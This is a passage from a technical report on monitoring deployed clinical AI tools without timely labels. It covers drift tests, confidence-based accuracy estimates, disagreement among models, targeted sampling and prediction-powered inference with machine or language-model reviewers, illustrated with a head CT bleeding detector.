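For subtler changes, researchers usually compare embeddings from two periods using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), with a permutation test to set the limit. This comparison can require many images. Kore and colleagues increased the share of male patients in samples of chest X-rays. With 4,000 images per sample, a method that combined embeddings with the model's outputs detected an increase of 40%. With 500, it detected none of the increases they tried. The invented hospital would need two months to collect 4,000 head scans, so monitoring without labels can still be slow.

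Detection also depended on the type of change. The same detector detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients aged 65 or older it detected only increases of 30% or more. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference.

*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that drift and accuracy do not always change together. Guan and Zhou tested a model that classifies small images of lymph node tissue as tumor or normal. The reference images came from three hospitals with the same type of scanner. Two other hospitals used different scanners, and Guan and Zhou drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each of them.

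At both hospitals, the MMD was about 25 times its normal value. The model's AUROC fell by about 0.25 at the first hospital, which is a severe loss, but rose slightly at the second. Another measure of distance was about 130 times its normal value at the first hospital and 270 times at the second, so by that measure the harmless change was the larger one. The 40 batches come from only two hospitals and can't show how often drift is harmful, but they show that the size of the drift is a poor guide to how much the model's performance falls.

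### Changes in the model's outputs

A change in the inputs can affect a model's accuracy in many ways, most of which also alter its outputs. *Black box shift estimation*, which Lipton, Wang and Smola published in 2018, uses the outputs to estimate how common the outcome has become. It starts from the *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the model gives each answer for each true answer, which the developer measures on labeled cases before release. The share of cases that receive answer *i* after release is then

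q(answer i) = Σⱼ p(answer i | truth j) × q(truth j)

The hospital observes the left side, and the confusion matrix supplies the probabilities p. With one equation for each answer, the hospital can solve for the unknown frequencies q(truth j). In matrix form, the solution is

q(truth) = C⁻¹ q(answer)

where C is the confusion matrix with each column adding up to 1. For a tool that answers only yes or no, this reduces to

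outcome frequency = (share flagged − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity − (1 − specificity))

The head CT tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and it normally flags 9.25% of scans. If it flags only 7.125%, the estimated frequency of bleeding is (0.07125 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 2.5%, half the usual 5%. The hospital can then correct for the label shift without labeling any new scans. The estimate is fairly rough, because with 2,000 scans and a true frequency of 5%, chance alone can produce estimates from about 3.5% to 6.5%.

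The method assumes a pure label shift, which leaves sensitivity and specificity unchanged, so it can't detect a fall in sensitivity. Suppose sensitivity drops to 80% while bleeds stay at 5%. The tool flags 175 scans a month instead of 185, and the formula gives a bleeding frequency of 4.4%. The hospital would conclude that bleeds had become rarer, when in fact the tool was missing twice as many as before.

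Monitoring the number of flags might miss the change entirely. That number varies by about 13 a month by chance, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect a drop of ten in only about one month in five.

### The seven-hospital study

*Black box shift detection* leaves out the formula and only tests whether the outputs have changed. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* applied it to 2010–2020 records from seven Toronto hospitals. The monitored model used 91 inputs, such as laboratory results, to predict each day whether a patient would die in the hospital within two weeks. The researchers first compared several detectors on artificial changes, such as added noise and swapped inputs, and chose an MMD test on the model's outputs. They then applied this test to known events and groups of patients.

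The detector raised an alarm when a model trained at community hospitals moved to academic hospitals, but not the other way round. It also raised one for younger patients and for patients admitted from nursing homes. At one hospital, it detected changes in how often doctors ordered two blood tests, BNP (a marker of heart failure) and D-dimer (a marker of blood clots). These changes mattered because the model's AUROC fell by 0.12 among patients with respiratory disease.

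Two other results show what such a detector can miss. The detector raised no alarm when two hospitals switched to a high-sensitivity troponin test, a change much like the new assay that Dolin and colleagues use as an example of a shift. An output test can detect a new assay only if the assay changes the predictions enough, and changing one of 91 inputs may not do so. The detector also found no shift when it compared the whole COVID-19 period with earlier data, although a 14-day rolling window revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave.

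The researchers also used the alarms to decide when to retrain the model. Retraining still needs outcomes, and the best version used the previous 60 days of data to allow for late labels, so the detector replaced labels only in deciding when to retrain. The paper reports that this raised the AUROC by 0.44 over a frozen model during the pandemic. A gain that large is hard to accept. An AUROC can't exceed 1, so the frozen model would have scored at most 0.56, little better than chance, yet the same study reports AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.87 for the main groups of diagnoses. An improvement is plausible, but its reported size is too doubtful for a hospital to plan around.

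These tests were simulations on past records. The researchers also chose which events to test, so the results don't show how many alarms the detector would raise in an ordinary year, or how many of them would point to a real problem.

### Accuracy estimated from the model's confidence

If a model's probabilities are well calibrated, the hospital can estimate its accuracy by adding up predicted risks instead of counting outcomes:

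estimated sensitivity = (sum of risks among flagged patients) / (sum of risks among all patients)

At hospital A, the flagged patients have an average predicted risk of 60%, and the other 900 patients have an average of 2.2%. These risks sum to about 60 and 20, so the estimated sensitivity is 60/80, or 75%, which is correct. Hospital B has the same scores and therefore the same estimate, but its true sensitivity is 50%.

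The method assumes that the model is still calibrated. In Kopanitsa's study, calibration usually failed first. The predictions became too extreme, which causes the formula to overestimate the model's accuracy.

A variant needs only a stable relation between confidence and error. Suppose a model was wrong on 8% of labeled cases before release. The hospital finds the confidence level that 8% of those cases fell below, say 65%. If 14% of new cases fall below 65%, the hospital estimates that the error rate has risen to 14%. This works even if the model is badly calibrated, as long as its calibration has not changed.

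Guan and Zhou used a simpler index that tracks confidence without converting it into an error rate. With *p* for the predicted probability of a tumor, it is

confidence index = 2 × average of |p − 0.5|

The index is 0 if every prediction is 50% and 1 if every prediction is 0% or 100%. At the hospital where the AUROC fell by about 0.25, the index dropped by 0.05 to 0.06 in every batch. At the other hospital, it rose by 0.09 to 0.12. The index therefore distinguished the harmful change from the harmless one, which the MMD had failed to do.

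That is encouraging but weak evidence. Guan and Zhou designed the index after plotting the predictions from the same two hospitals, so they still have to test it on data from other hospitals. Half the images in every batch showed tumors, but in practice the proportion changes, which alone could change the index. A model that becomes confidently wrong would also pass the check.

### Replacing true errors with estimated errors

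A model's own confidence is only one way to predict where it will be wrong. Amoukou and colleagues, at J.P. Morgan, train a second model to do this. They then apply the sequential test of Podkopaev and Ramdas to the estimated errors, so that a user can check the result after every case. The procedure works as follows:

1. The user trains the *error estimator* on labeled cases to predict the size of the first model's error from the inputs.
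2. On other labeled cases, the user chooses two cutoffs. One defines a high error. The other is the estimated error above which the estimator flags a case. The search looks for the pair that catches the most high-error cases while keeping false flags below a chosen share of all flags, such as 20%.
3. After release, the monitor tracks the share of cases that the estimator flags.
4. It subtracts the share that the estimator flagged wrongly in the labeled data, along with an allowance for chance. The result is a lower bound on the share of high-error cases since release.
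5. It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds the baseline by more than the tolerated amount.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 labeled cases have a high error. The estimator flags 80 cases, 64 correctly and 16 wrongly. After release, it flags 14% of patients. If wrongly flagged cases are still at most 1.6% of the total, at least 12.4% of patients have a high error, up 2.4 points from the original 10%, leaving aside the allowance for chance. A second version of the test is more sensitive because it compares the 12.4% with the 6.4% that the estimator correctly flagged at baseline, an increase of six points.

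The key assumption is that wrong flags do not become more common. If a new scanner produces images that look difficult but that the first model handles well, the estimator may flag many of them, and the monitor will count them as errors. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption in their experiments, but they don't claim that it always holds exactly.

Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only false alarms. Hospital B's charts are the same as hospital A's, so the estimator would flag the same share of patients at both, and the test would not raise an alarm.

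In experiments on four datasets, one of them from a US health survey, Amoukou and colleagues removed certain groups from the training data and gradually brought them back after release. The test detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version, which averaged the estimated errors without choosing cutoffs, detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. These results are good given that the error estimators explained at most about a quarter of the variation in errors. But the design favored the method, because errors are easiest to predict from the inputs when they are concentrated in recognizable groups.

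A more realistic experiment used census data. For each US state, the researchers trained a model on 2014 data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to other states and years. The test detected only 48% of the harmful shifts. Under 2% of its alarms were false, and on average the alarm came about 430 cases after the change. An alarm from such a monitor would be useful, but the absence of one would be little evidence that no harmful shift had occurred.

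### Disagreement among several models

Models trained for the same task tend to agree on easy cases and disagree on hard ones. A rise in disagreement may therefore mean that the deployed model is receiving more cases it can't handle. This assumes that when the deployed model is wrong, at least some of the others give a different answer.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces a monitor called D3M based on this idea. The last layer of the network produces a range of plausible outputs for each case instead of a single one. Before release, the monitor takes a random sample of ordinary cases, draws many alternative sets of predictions from those ranges and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the main predictions. It repeats this for many samples to establish the normal range of these rates. After release,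 it does the same with each new batch and raises an alarm if the batch's rate is higher than, for example, 90% of those recorded before release.

The next table shows how often four methods detected a harmful change at a 10% false-alarm rate. The first column gives results for heart disease patients from different hospitals, and the others for the lymph node images that Guan and Zhou later used. Detectron, an older disagreement method, has to train new models during monitoring and needs continued access to the original training data.

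| Method | 50 heart patients | 10 tissue images | 50 tissue images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box shift detection | 46% | 16% | 87% |
| MMD on learned features | 27% | 42% | 69% |
| Detectron | 82% | 97% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 89% | 99% |

Both disagreement methods did better than the tests for a change in distribution, but D3M's results were unstable. On the heart data, its detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs, so two hospitals that installed it could get very different results from it.

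A monitor should detect harmful changes without raising alarms over harmless ones, and Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on both. They trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then applied it to data from later six-month periods. The model's performance hardly changed, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually added patients outside that range, performance fell, and D3M and the other methods detected the fall. These are the right comparisons for a clinical monitor, but they cover only one kind of harmless change and one kind of harmful change.

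D3M requires a particular last layer, which the developer has to build into the model. Hospitals can't add that layer to a commercial product whose inner workings they can't access.

Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, designed a monitor at Stanford for such closed products. They trained five separate networks to detect bleeding on head CT and compared their outputs with those of an FDA-cleared tool on 2,919 scans.

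| | Tool correct | Tool wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five networks agree with the tool | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 | 35% |

Agreement is therefore a strong indicator of whether the tool is right. But in 138 of the tool's 592 errors, or 23%, all five networks made the same mistake. Most of these scans showed extremely faint bleeds or features that closely resembled bleeding. Hospitals most need help with such scans, but the networks are least independent of the tool on them.

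Fang and colleagues intend the system mainly to warn radiologists about individual scans. For scans that the tool calls positive, they judged the gain in accuracy worth the false alarms at every bleeding rate they considered. For scans that it calls negative, which include the bleeds it misses, they judged the gain worth the false alarms only when 30% of scans showed bleeding. At a rate of 5%, as in the invented hospital, false alarms affected 1.4% of cases and the relative gain in accuracy was 0.41%.

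A hospital could monitor a tool over time by counting disagreements each month. At the rate in this study, at least one network would disagree with the tool on about 890 of 2,000 monthly scans, give or take 22 by chance. If the tool's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, it would miss ten more bleeds a month, far too few to stand out from that variation. Counting only scans on which most of the networks disagree with the tool would lower the number of disagreements expected in a normal month. The method should work best after a faulty software update, which would affect the tool but not the five networks, and less well after a change of scanner, which could cause errors in all six.

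The system also shifts the labeling work to training. Fang and colleagues trained the networks on 18,370 labeled scans, and the benefit of more data leveled off at around 10,000. A direct test for a five-point fall in sensitivity takes about 5,060 labeled scans. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the training labels can come from elsewhere and serve many hospitals for years, but every new task needs its own set. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, name this requirement as a limit on adoption. They also report that the monitor performed unevenly across gender, age and racial groups.

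### Acting before the outcomes arrive

Whether a shift counts as harmless depends partly on how researchers measure harm. When Kore and colleagues increased the share of patients from one hospital site, average scores across 14 chest conditions changed by less than 3%, but scores for some individual conditions changed more. An alarm that seems false when the hospital checks the average may therefore point to a real problem with one disease. *TRIAGE*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, warns that stable totals can hide drift in vulnerable groups. After an alarm about the data, it makes sense to label cases from the patients or machines that changed instead of a random sample of all cases.

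Kopanitsa argues that hospitals should monitor label-free signals first and use outcomes later to check their conclusions. Staff would continuously watch missing data, delays and the distribution of scores, and investigate a change within days or weeks. If the change looked dangerous, they would act before the outcomes were known. The case for this order is strongest when labels are slow, as in the outpatient system whose diagnoses took two to eight weeks to confirm. These signals also appear before doctors respond to a prediction, so treatment distorts them less than it distorts outcomes.

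The proposed early actions include repairing the workflow, adjusting thresholds, recalibrating the model and suspending it. A hospital can repair a broken data feed without further evidence, because missing values are a fault whether or not they affect accuracy. Suspension can also be justified if the tool is receiving the wrong kind of image. Recalibration, however, requires knowing how often patients with a given score have the outcome. A hospital that changed its thresholds because the scores had shifted could make a good model worse if its patients really had become sicker.

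Checking outcomes only after an alarm also isn't enough, because hospital B would never have an alarm. Kopanitsa's plan includes periodic reviews of outcomes for this reason, and *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of methods for detecting drift, describes label-based checks as better suited to scheduled audits than to real-time monitoring. If a hospital records which label-free alarms the audits confirm, it can also use them to evaluate its detectors. If labels confirmed a loss of accuracy after only two of 20 alarms from one detector, the hospital would have grounds to raise that detector's limit or replace it.

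## Making a small number of labels go further

A random audit of the head CT tool takes about 5,060 scans to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85%. A hospital can reduce that number by choosing scans that are likely to reveal errors. It can also let software label every scan and have clinicians correct the result. With either approach, the estimated error rate will be wrong if the hospital ignores how it obtained the labels.

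### Choosing which cases to label

In *simple random sampling*, every case has the same chance of review, so the error rate in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the overall rate. But reviewers spend most of their time on easy cases. Of the 1,815 unflagged head scans in a typical month, only ten contain a missed bleed.

*Stratified sampling* divides the cases into groups and samples each group at its own rate. Suppose the hospital reviews all 185 flagged scans and a random 10% of the unflagged ones, about 182. In a typical month, the reviewers find 95 false flags and one missed bleed, or 96 errors in 367 scans. The error rate in this sample is 26%, but the tool's true error rate is 5.25%. The sample's rate is higher because the tool is wrong much more often on flagged scans, which make up half of the sample but only 9% of all scans.

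To remove this bias, the hospital divides each error by the probability that it would review that scan:

estimated error rate = (1/N) × Σ eᵢ/πᵢ

Here N is the number of scans in the month, eᵢ is 1 if the tool was wrong on reviewed scan *i* and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the probability of reviewing that scan. The result is (95/1 + 1/0.1)/2,000 = 5.25%, which is correct. The correction works here because the hospital sets the probabilities and picks the scans at random. It failed for selective biopsies because doctors had chosen whom to test for reasons nobody recorded.

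However, reweighting doesn't reduce the effect of chance. Each missed bleed in the 10% sample counts as ten, so the estimated number of missed bleeds can only be 0, 10, 20 and so on. In 35% of typical months, the reviewers would find no missed bleeds and calculate a sensitivity of 100%.

The hospital can do better if it has some idea where the missed bleeds are. Suppose it ranks the unflagged scans using the tool's score or a second model. Each month it reviews all flagged scans, the 165 most doubtful unflagged scans and a random quarter of the rest, about 760 scans in total. The next table shows roughly what it takes to detect the fall to 85%, with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power.

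| Share of missed bleeds that are among the 165 doubtful scans | Reviews | Months |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2,180 | 2.9 |
| 80% | 2,940 | 3.9 |
| 50% | 4,470 | 5.9 |
| 9% (no better than chance) | 6,550 | 8.6 |

Reviewing every scan takes 5,060 reviews and 2.5 months. A good ranking saves more than half of the reviews but makes the hospital wait slightly longer, and a useless ranking requires more reviews than using no ranking. The ranking may also get worse when the tool does, if the tool starts to miss bleeds while reporting high confidence that they are absent.

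*Uncertainty-based sampling* gives each case its own probability of review. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) make this probability proportional to a model's uncertainty. For a yes-or-no answer with predicted probability *p*, they define uncertainty as twice the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. A scan with a 30% predicted risk of bleeding has an uncertainty of 0.6, and one with a 3% risk has 0.06, so the first scan is ten times as likely to be reviewed. For numerical outcomes, they train a second model to predict the size of the first model's error.

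A confident mistake can distort the estimate under this rule. If a missed bleed had a 1 in 500 chance of review and happened to be picked, it would add 500 missed bleeds to the estimate. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix in some simple random sampling. If the hospital can review 200 of 2,000 scans and picks half of those 200 at random, every scan has at least a 5% chance of review and no error counts more than 20 times.

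Dolin and colleagues suggest always labeling the case with the highest uncertainty score. This is a common way to choose training data but unsuitable for measuring an error rate. Cases with low scores would never be reviewed, so the estimate would miss the tool's confident mistakes, and reweighting could not correct for this.

If reviewers label cases one at a time, the selection probabilities can change after every label. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, use weights from earlier work that allow for this. The *m*-th of M labels gets the weight

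vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × ( 1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1 )

where qₘ is the probability with which the hospital chose that case from those still unlabeled. The average of the weighted errors is an unbiased estimate of the error rate. Under simple random sampling, every weight is 1. For the first of 200 labels from 2,000 scans, a scan with ten times the usual chance of selection gets a weight of 0.19, and a scan with a tenth of the usual chance gets 9.1.

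### Two-sample tests that choose their own cases

Dolin's three co-authors had already worked on tests that need few labels. In *A label-efficient two-sample test*, Li, Dasarathy and colleagues (2021) consider two groups of people whose measurements are cheap to collect but whose group membership is expensive to determine. In their medical example, the groups are people with high and low levels of amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Measuring amyloid requires an expensive scan, whereas cognitive tests are cheap. The null hypothesis is that both groups have the same distribution of cognitive scores.

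The test has three stages:

1. Researchers scan a small random sample, such as 50 people, and train a classifier to estimate each person's probability of high amyloid from the cognitive scores.
2. They spend half of the remaining scans on the people with the highest probabilities and half on those with the lowest. Li and colleagues call this a *bimodal query*.
3. They connect all scanned people in a network that links similar scores, using the shortest possible total length of links. They then count the links between people from different groups. If the groups differ, few links cross from one to the other.

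The bimodal query does the opposite of uncertainty-based sampling. It selects people for labeling where any difference between the two groups should be easiest to see, and avoids borderline people because both groups are mixed together there.

Choosing cases this way does not cause extra false alarms. If the null hypothesis is true, the cognitive scores contain no information about amyloid, so selecting people by their scores can't favor any pattern of amyloid results. The researchers can still use a permutation test, which shuffles the results among the selected people. The proof requires that the classifier learn only from the random sample, not from the later scans. The researchers don't need to reweight the data, because they are testing for a relationship, not estimating a rate.

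On the Alzheimer's data, the bimodal query led to fewer missed alarms than random selection when there were few scans. *Active Sequential Two-Sample Testing* (Li, Kadambi and colleagues, 2023) added the option of stopping early. After ten random labels, its method repeatedly picks the person with the highest or lowest probability of high amyloid, each with a 50% chance, and updates the classifier after every result.

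The sequential test is a bet like the earlier ones. The classifier assigns a probability to each result before seeing it, and the test compares these probabilities with the best single frequency that fits all the results so far. If the classifier gives the correct result an 80% probability for each of seven people, four in one group and three in the other, one unit of money becomes 25. This is more than 20, so the test rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level. Ville's inequality limits false alarms for any method of choosing cases, as long as the classifier uses only earlier labels for each prediction.

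On simulated data in which the groups differed slightly, the active test used 109 labels on average, while one that chose cases at random used 451. On the Alzheimer's data, the averages were 47 and 86 with one type of classifier. Across three types of classifier and four group proportions, the active test used 36% to 62% fewer scans. Li and colleagues also show that a poor classifier can cancel the advantage by directing the test to the wrong cases.

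These savings do not transfer directly to monitoring. When a hospital compares scans from before and after release, it already knows which period each scan belongs to, but not whether the scan shows a bleed. The hospital could use the active test to check whether the tool's errors are related to patients' characteristics, but they probably are even on the day of release, since some bleeds are harder to see than others. A test for deterioration has to detect whether that relationship has changed, which requires a new version of the method. Dolin and colleagues cite this work as a promising direction but do not provide such a version.

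### Correcting machine labels with clinician labels

A hospital can also have software check every case. This *machine reviewer* may be a second image model or a language model that reads the radiologist's report. Its labels are easy to get but sometimes wrong, so using them alone gives a biased estimate of the error rate, however many there are.

*Prediction-powered inference* measures this bias and subtracts it. In the paper that introduced the method, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate an average as follows:

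estimate = (1/N) Σ fⱼ − (1/n) Σ (fᵢ − yᵢ)

The first sum covers *N* cases with only a machine label, and the second covers *n* randomly chosen cases that a clinician has also labeled. In monitoring, *f* is 1 if the machine reviewer marks the tool's output as wrong, and *y* is 1 if the clinician does.

Suppose the machine reviewer finds errors in 11.5% of 10,000 scans. On another 400 scans, it finds 50 errors and the clinicians find 42. The machine reviewer overcounts by 8/400, or two percentage points, so the estimated error rate is 9.5%. This estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the machine reviewer is, provided that both sets of scans come from the same population and the reviewer's developers did not train it on either set. Any mistakes the clinicians make still carry over into the estimate.

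The machine reviewer's quality affects the precision of the estimate. Its variance is

σ²(f − y)/n + σ²(f)/N

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this number on each side. Clinicians' labels alone would give a variance of σ²(y)/n. The machine labels therefore help when N is large and *f* − *y* varies less than *y*.

Suppose the tool is wrong on 10% of scans, and on 4% of scans the machine reviewer and the clinicians disagree about whether it is wrong, with half of the disagreements in each direction. The variance of *y* is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The difference *f* − *y* is 1 on 2% of scans, −1 on another 2% and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 0.04. If machine labels are plentiful, 400 clinician reviews estimate the error rate with a variance of 0.04/400 = 0.0001. Without machine labels, the same variance would take 900 reviews, since 0.09/900 = 0.0001. With 10,000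 machine-labeled scans, the 400 reviews give the same precision as about 830 clinician reviews alone, and with 2,000 they give the same precision as about 620.

By the usual sample-size formula, detecting a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15% would take 99 clinician reviews instead of 253 if machine labels are plentiful and their disagreement with clinicians stays at 4%. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with an R package for planning such studies.

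A less accurate machine reviewer can make the estimate worse. If it disagrees with clinicians on 12% of scans, the variance rises to 0.12, and 400 clinician reviews give an estimate only as precise as 300 would without the machine. Multiplying every machine label by a constant λ between 0 and 1 remedies this. Setting λ to 0 ignores the machine reviewer. With λ = 0.5, the same 400 reviews are as precise as 436 without the machine. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues recommend 1 for a reviewer that closely tracks the true errors and 0.5 as a cautious choice. If machine and clinician labels vary equally, λ = 1 helps when their correlation is above 0.5, and λ = 0.5 helps when it is above 0.25.

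The rates of rare errors are much harder to estimate. The head CT tool misses a bleed on only 0.5% of all scans, so the variance of a clinician's label for this error is about 0.005. If a machine reviewer disagreed with clinicians about missed bleeds on 4% of scans, combining its labels with 400 clinician reviews would give only the precision of 50 clinician reviews alone. Choosing a better λ would avoid this loss but bring little gain. A machine reviewer that is good enough for estimating the overall error rate can be of little use for estimating sensitivity, which matters more to patients.

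Targeted sampling helps with this. Zrnic and Candès combine it with machine labels in a single estimate:

estimate = (1/N) Σ [ fᵢ + (yᵢ − fᵢ) ξᵢ/πᵢ ]

N is the total number of cases, ξᵢ is 1 if a clinician reviews case *i* and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is again the probability of review. If every case has the same probability, this is ordinary prediction-powered inference. The best probability for a case is proportional to the typical size of the machine reviewer's error on similar cases.

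For example, suppose the 4% disagreement is unevenly spread. The machine reviewer is confident on 80% of scans and disagrees with clinicians on 1% of them, but it disagrees on 16% of the other scans. The best design samples the uncertain scans at four times the rate of the confident ones, so half of the reviews go to them. With plentiful machine labels, 400 reviews are then as informative as about 1,400 would otherwise be. For missed bleeds, the same principle suggests that clinicians should review every scan on which the machine reviewer reports a miss, and a random sample of the rest.

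Zrnic and Candès tested the method on opinion surveys, census data and protein research. In the best case, it saved more than 80% of the labels that ordinary sampling would need. None of the tests involved a clinical tool whose performance was declining.

### Following the error rate with both kinds of label

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* adds machine labels to the sequential test of Podkopaev and Ramdas. At each step, the monitor receives one case with a true label and 15 with only machine labels. The limit on false alarms does not depend on how accurate the machine labels are, which is an advantage over fully label-free methods. The monitor can change how much it relies on machine labels over time, but only using earlier data.

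The savings in the experiments were smaller than one might expect from the variance formula. In one experiment, a small language model answered questions from several collections, two of them medical, and the questions became harder after step 200. The average error passed the tolerated level at step 280. A monitor using only true labels raised an alarm at about step 530, and one that also used machine labels raised it at about step 500.

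Better machine reviewers helped more. When reliance on machine labels was adjustable, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest of five language models as the reviewer and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 is now well behind the best models, so a current one might do better. Results were similar in another experiment, which monitored a medical language model as questions from another field were gradually added.

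The savings are modest partly because correcting for machine labels widens the range of possible estimates. A single error is 0 or 1, but the corrected estimate at one step can lie anywhere between −1 and 2, and a test that guarantees its false-alarm rate has to allow for this. The experiments permitted a total false-alarm risk of 25%. A hospital that wanted 5% would have to wait longer for an alarm.

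*Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) applies the correction to e-values and includes a case study on detecting change points. The user can stop at any time and can keep improving the machine reviewer with the new labels. The paper reports good results at data costs often 100 to 1,000 times lower. The hospital shouldn't expect similar savings from a machine reviewer with 4% disagreement, because with random sampling the variance formula limits savings to about 56% of reviews, or 60% with the best λ.

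### Billing codes and earlier outcomes

Machine reviewers are only one source of *surrogate labels*, which are cheaper stand-ins for the true label. Dolin and colleagues list billing codes, laboratory results and earlier outcomes, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90, as other sources. They also mention combining several weak sources, such as simple rules and medical knowledge bases. They warn that surrogates can be noisy and degrade over time.

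Prediction-powered inference works with any of these, because *f* can be a billing code or a model's output. If the true label is costly but available, clinicians can review a random sample of this month's charts and correct the codes. A new billing rule would then make the estimate less precise but would not bias it.

More clinician time can't produce labels for outcomes that haven't happened yet, but a hospital can estimate their rate from earlier outcomes. Suppose that last year 12% of patients returned within 30 days and 20% within 90. This month's 30-day rate is 13%, so the hospital adds last year's difference of eight points and estimates a 90-day rate of 21%. The estimate is valid only if the relation between early and late outcomes has stayed the same. If a new outpatient clinic has reduced the difference to five points by preventing later returns, the true rate will be 18%. Early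 outcomes can be reason enough to investigate, but the hospital still has to check the result when the 90 days are over.

Dolin and colleagues also propose training a surrogate model to predict the true label from the patient's data and the monitored model's prediction. Including that prediction may make the surrogate more accurate on past cases, but it could also lead the surrogate to repeat the monitored model's mistakes, which monitoring would then miss.

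### Language models as label extractors and graders

A language model can turn a radiology report into a label by identifying whether the radiologist found a bleed. This is easier than judging the scan, but the model can misread the report. The radiologist may mention an old bleed that has resolved, rule out a new one or write that a small one can't be excluded.

High agreement with human readers does not guarantee that the labels are good enough. Suppose the language model recognizes 95% of reports that describe a bleed and wrongly finds one in 1% of the others. It agrees with human readers on 98.8% of reports, with a kappa of 0.88, which most researchers would consider excellent. But the imperfect reviewer in the earlier example had the same error rates, and they make the head CT tool's sensitivity appear to be 76% instead of 90%.

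As in that example, rechecking only the positive labels removes most of the problem. At 2.5 minutes each, rechecking 114 reports takes less than five hours a month. A hospital that evaluates a label extractor should therefore check how often its positive labels are right, as well as how often it agrees with people overall.

Grading generated notes requires more judgment. The earlier audit of visit notes took 150 clinician reviews, or about 44 hours, to detect a rise from 5% to 10% in the share of seriously wrong notes. Suppose a language model that reads the transcripts disagrees with clinicians on 2% of notes, evenly in both directions. If machine grades were plentiful, the formula implies that 50 clinician reviews, or about 15 hours, would be enough.

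That calculation is too optimistic, because 50 notes contain only one disagreement on average. In 36% of such samples, the language model's grades would match the clinicians' on every note. The estimated error in the machine grades would then be zero, and the formula would give a confidence interval that is far too narrow. The hospital would have to review 250 notes to expect even five disagreements, which is more than it would need to review without the language model. Angelopoulos and colleagues also provide intervals that don't rely on this approximation, but these are usually wider. For rare errors, machine grades are therefore more useful for making an audit of several hundred notes more precise than for replacing most of the clinicians' reviews in a small one.

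### Checking the machine reviewer

A machine reviewer's accuracy can change even if the monitored tool does not, because the reviewer's vendor may update it or radiologists may start using a new report template. Suppose the reviewer used to report false errors on 2% of scans and miss real ones on another 2%, so that its total count was right. After an update, it still misses 2% but reports false errors on 5%. The tool's apparent error rate rises from 10% to 13%, and a hospital that still relied on its old correction could get a false alarm. A reviewer that started missing more real errors could hide a decline in the tool's performance.

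With a new random sample of 400 clinician reviews, the estimate would return to 10% on average, but the machine reviewer would add less precision than before. The estimate would be about as precise as one from 520 clinician reviews alone, instead of 900. Clinicians therefore have to keep labeling a random sample in every period, even if the machine reviewer has performed well for years.

The hospital can use the same reviews to monitor the machine reviewer by charting how often it disagrees with the clinician. Detecting a rise in disagreement from 4% to 8% takes about 190 reviews. The hospital can also rerun the machine reviewer on old clinician-labeled cases after every software update. This takes no new clinician time, but it won't reveal problems caused by new kinds of patients or reports.

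Mistakes that the machine reviewer shares with the tool are the most dangerous, because their answers match and nothing looks wrong. Fang and colleagues found that all five of their comparison networks repeated 23% of a head CT tool's errors. In the most extreme case, the tool reviews itself. If it only judges whether its answer was right, it never reports an error, and prediction-powered inference gives the same result as the clinicians' labels alone. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* reported a small benefit from this arrangement by using an image model's confidence instead of its yes-or-no answers. The alarm came at about step 760, compared with 790 for true labels alone.

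Partial overlap is more likely in practice. Suppose the tool's error rate rises from 10% to 15%, and the machine reviewer accepts all the new errors as correct. The machine labels still indicate an error rate of 10%, so a monitor using only these labels would show no change. The clinicians' sample corrects the estimate to 15% on average, but disagreement between the clinicians and the machine reviewer rises from 4% to 9%, which makes the estimate less precise. A test planned for 80% power with 99 clinician reviews would detect the change only about half the time if it calculated its limit from the observed disagreements.

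A hospital can reduce the overlap between the tool's mistakes and the machine reviewer's by choosing a reviewer from another developer, trained on different data and, if possible, given different information. A language model that reads the radiologist's report is less likely than a second image model to repeat an image model's mistakes, unless the radiologist saw the tool's answer before writing the report. The clinicians who check the random sample should not see the tool's answer or the machine reviewer's.

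## What regulators expect monitoring to show

Scaida BrainCT-ICH, a head CT tool that the FDA cleared in 2025, had to meet criteria that specified a metric, a threshold and an error rate before release. Rules that apply after release rarely specify all three, and they seldom state where the labels should come from.

These documents also differ in legal force. Statutes and regulations bind the companies they cover, and sometimes hospitals. An FDA guidance document explains how the agency interprets the law, but companies may comply in other ways. A discussion paper is only a request for opinions.

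### Binding duties in the United States

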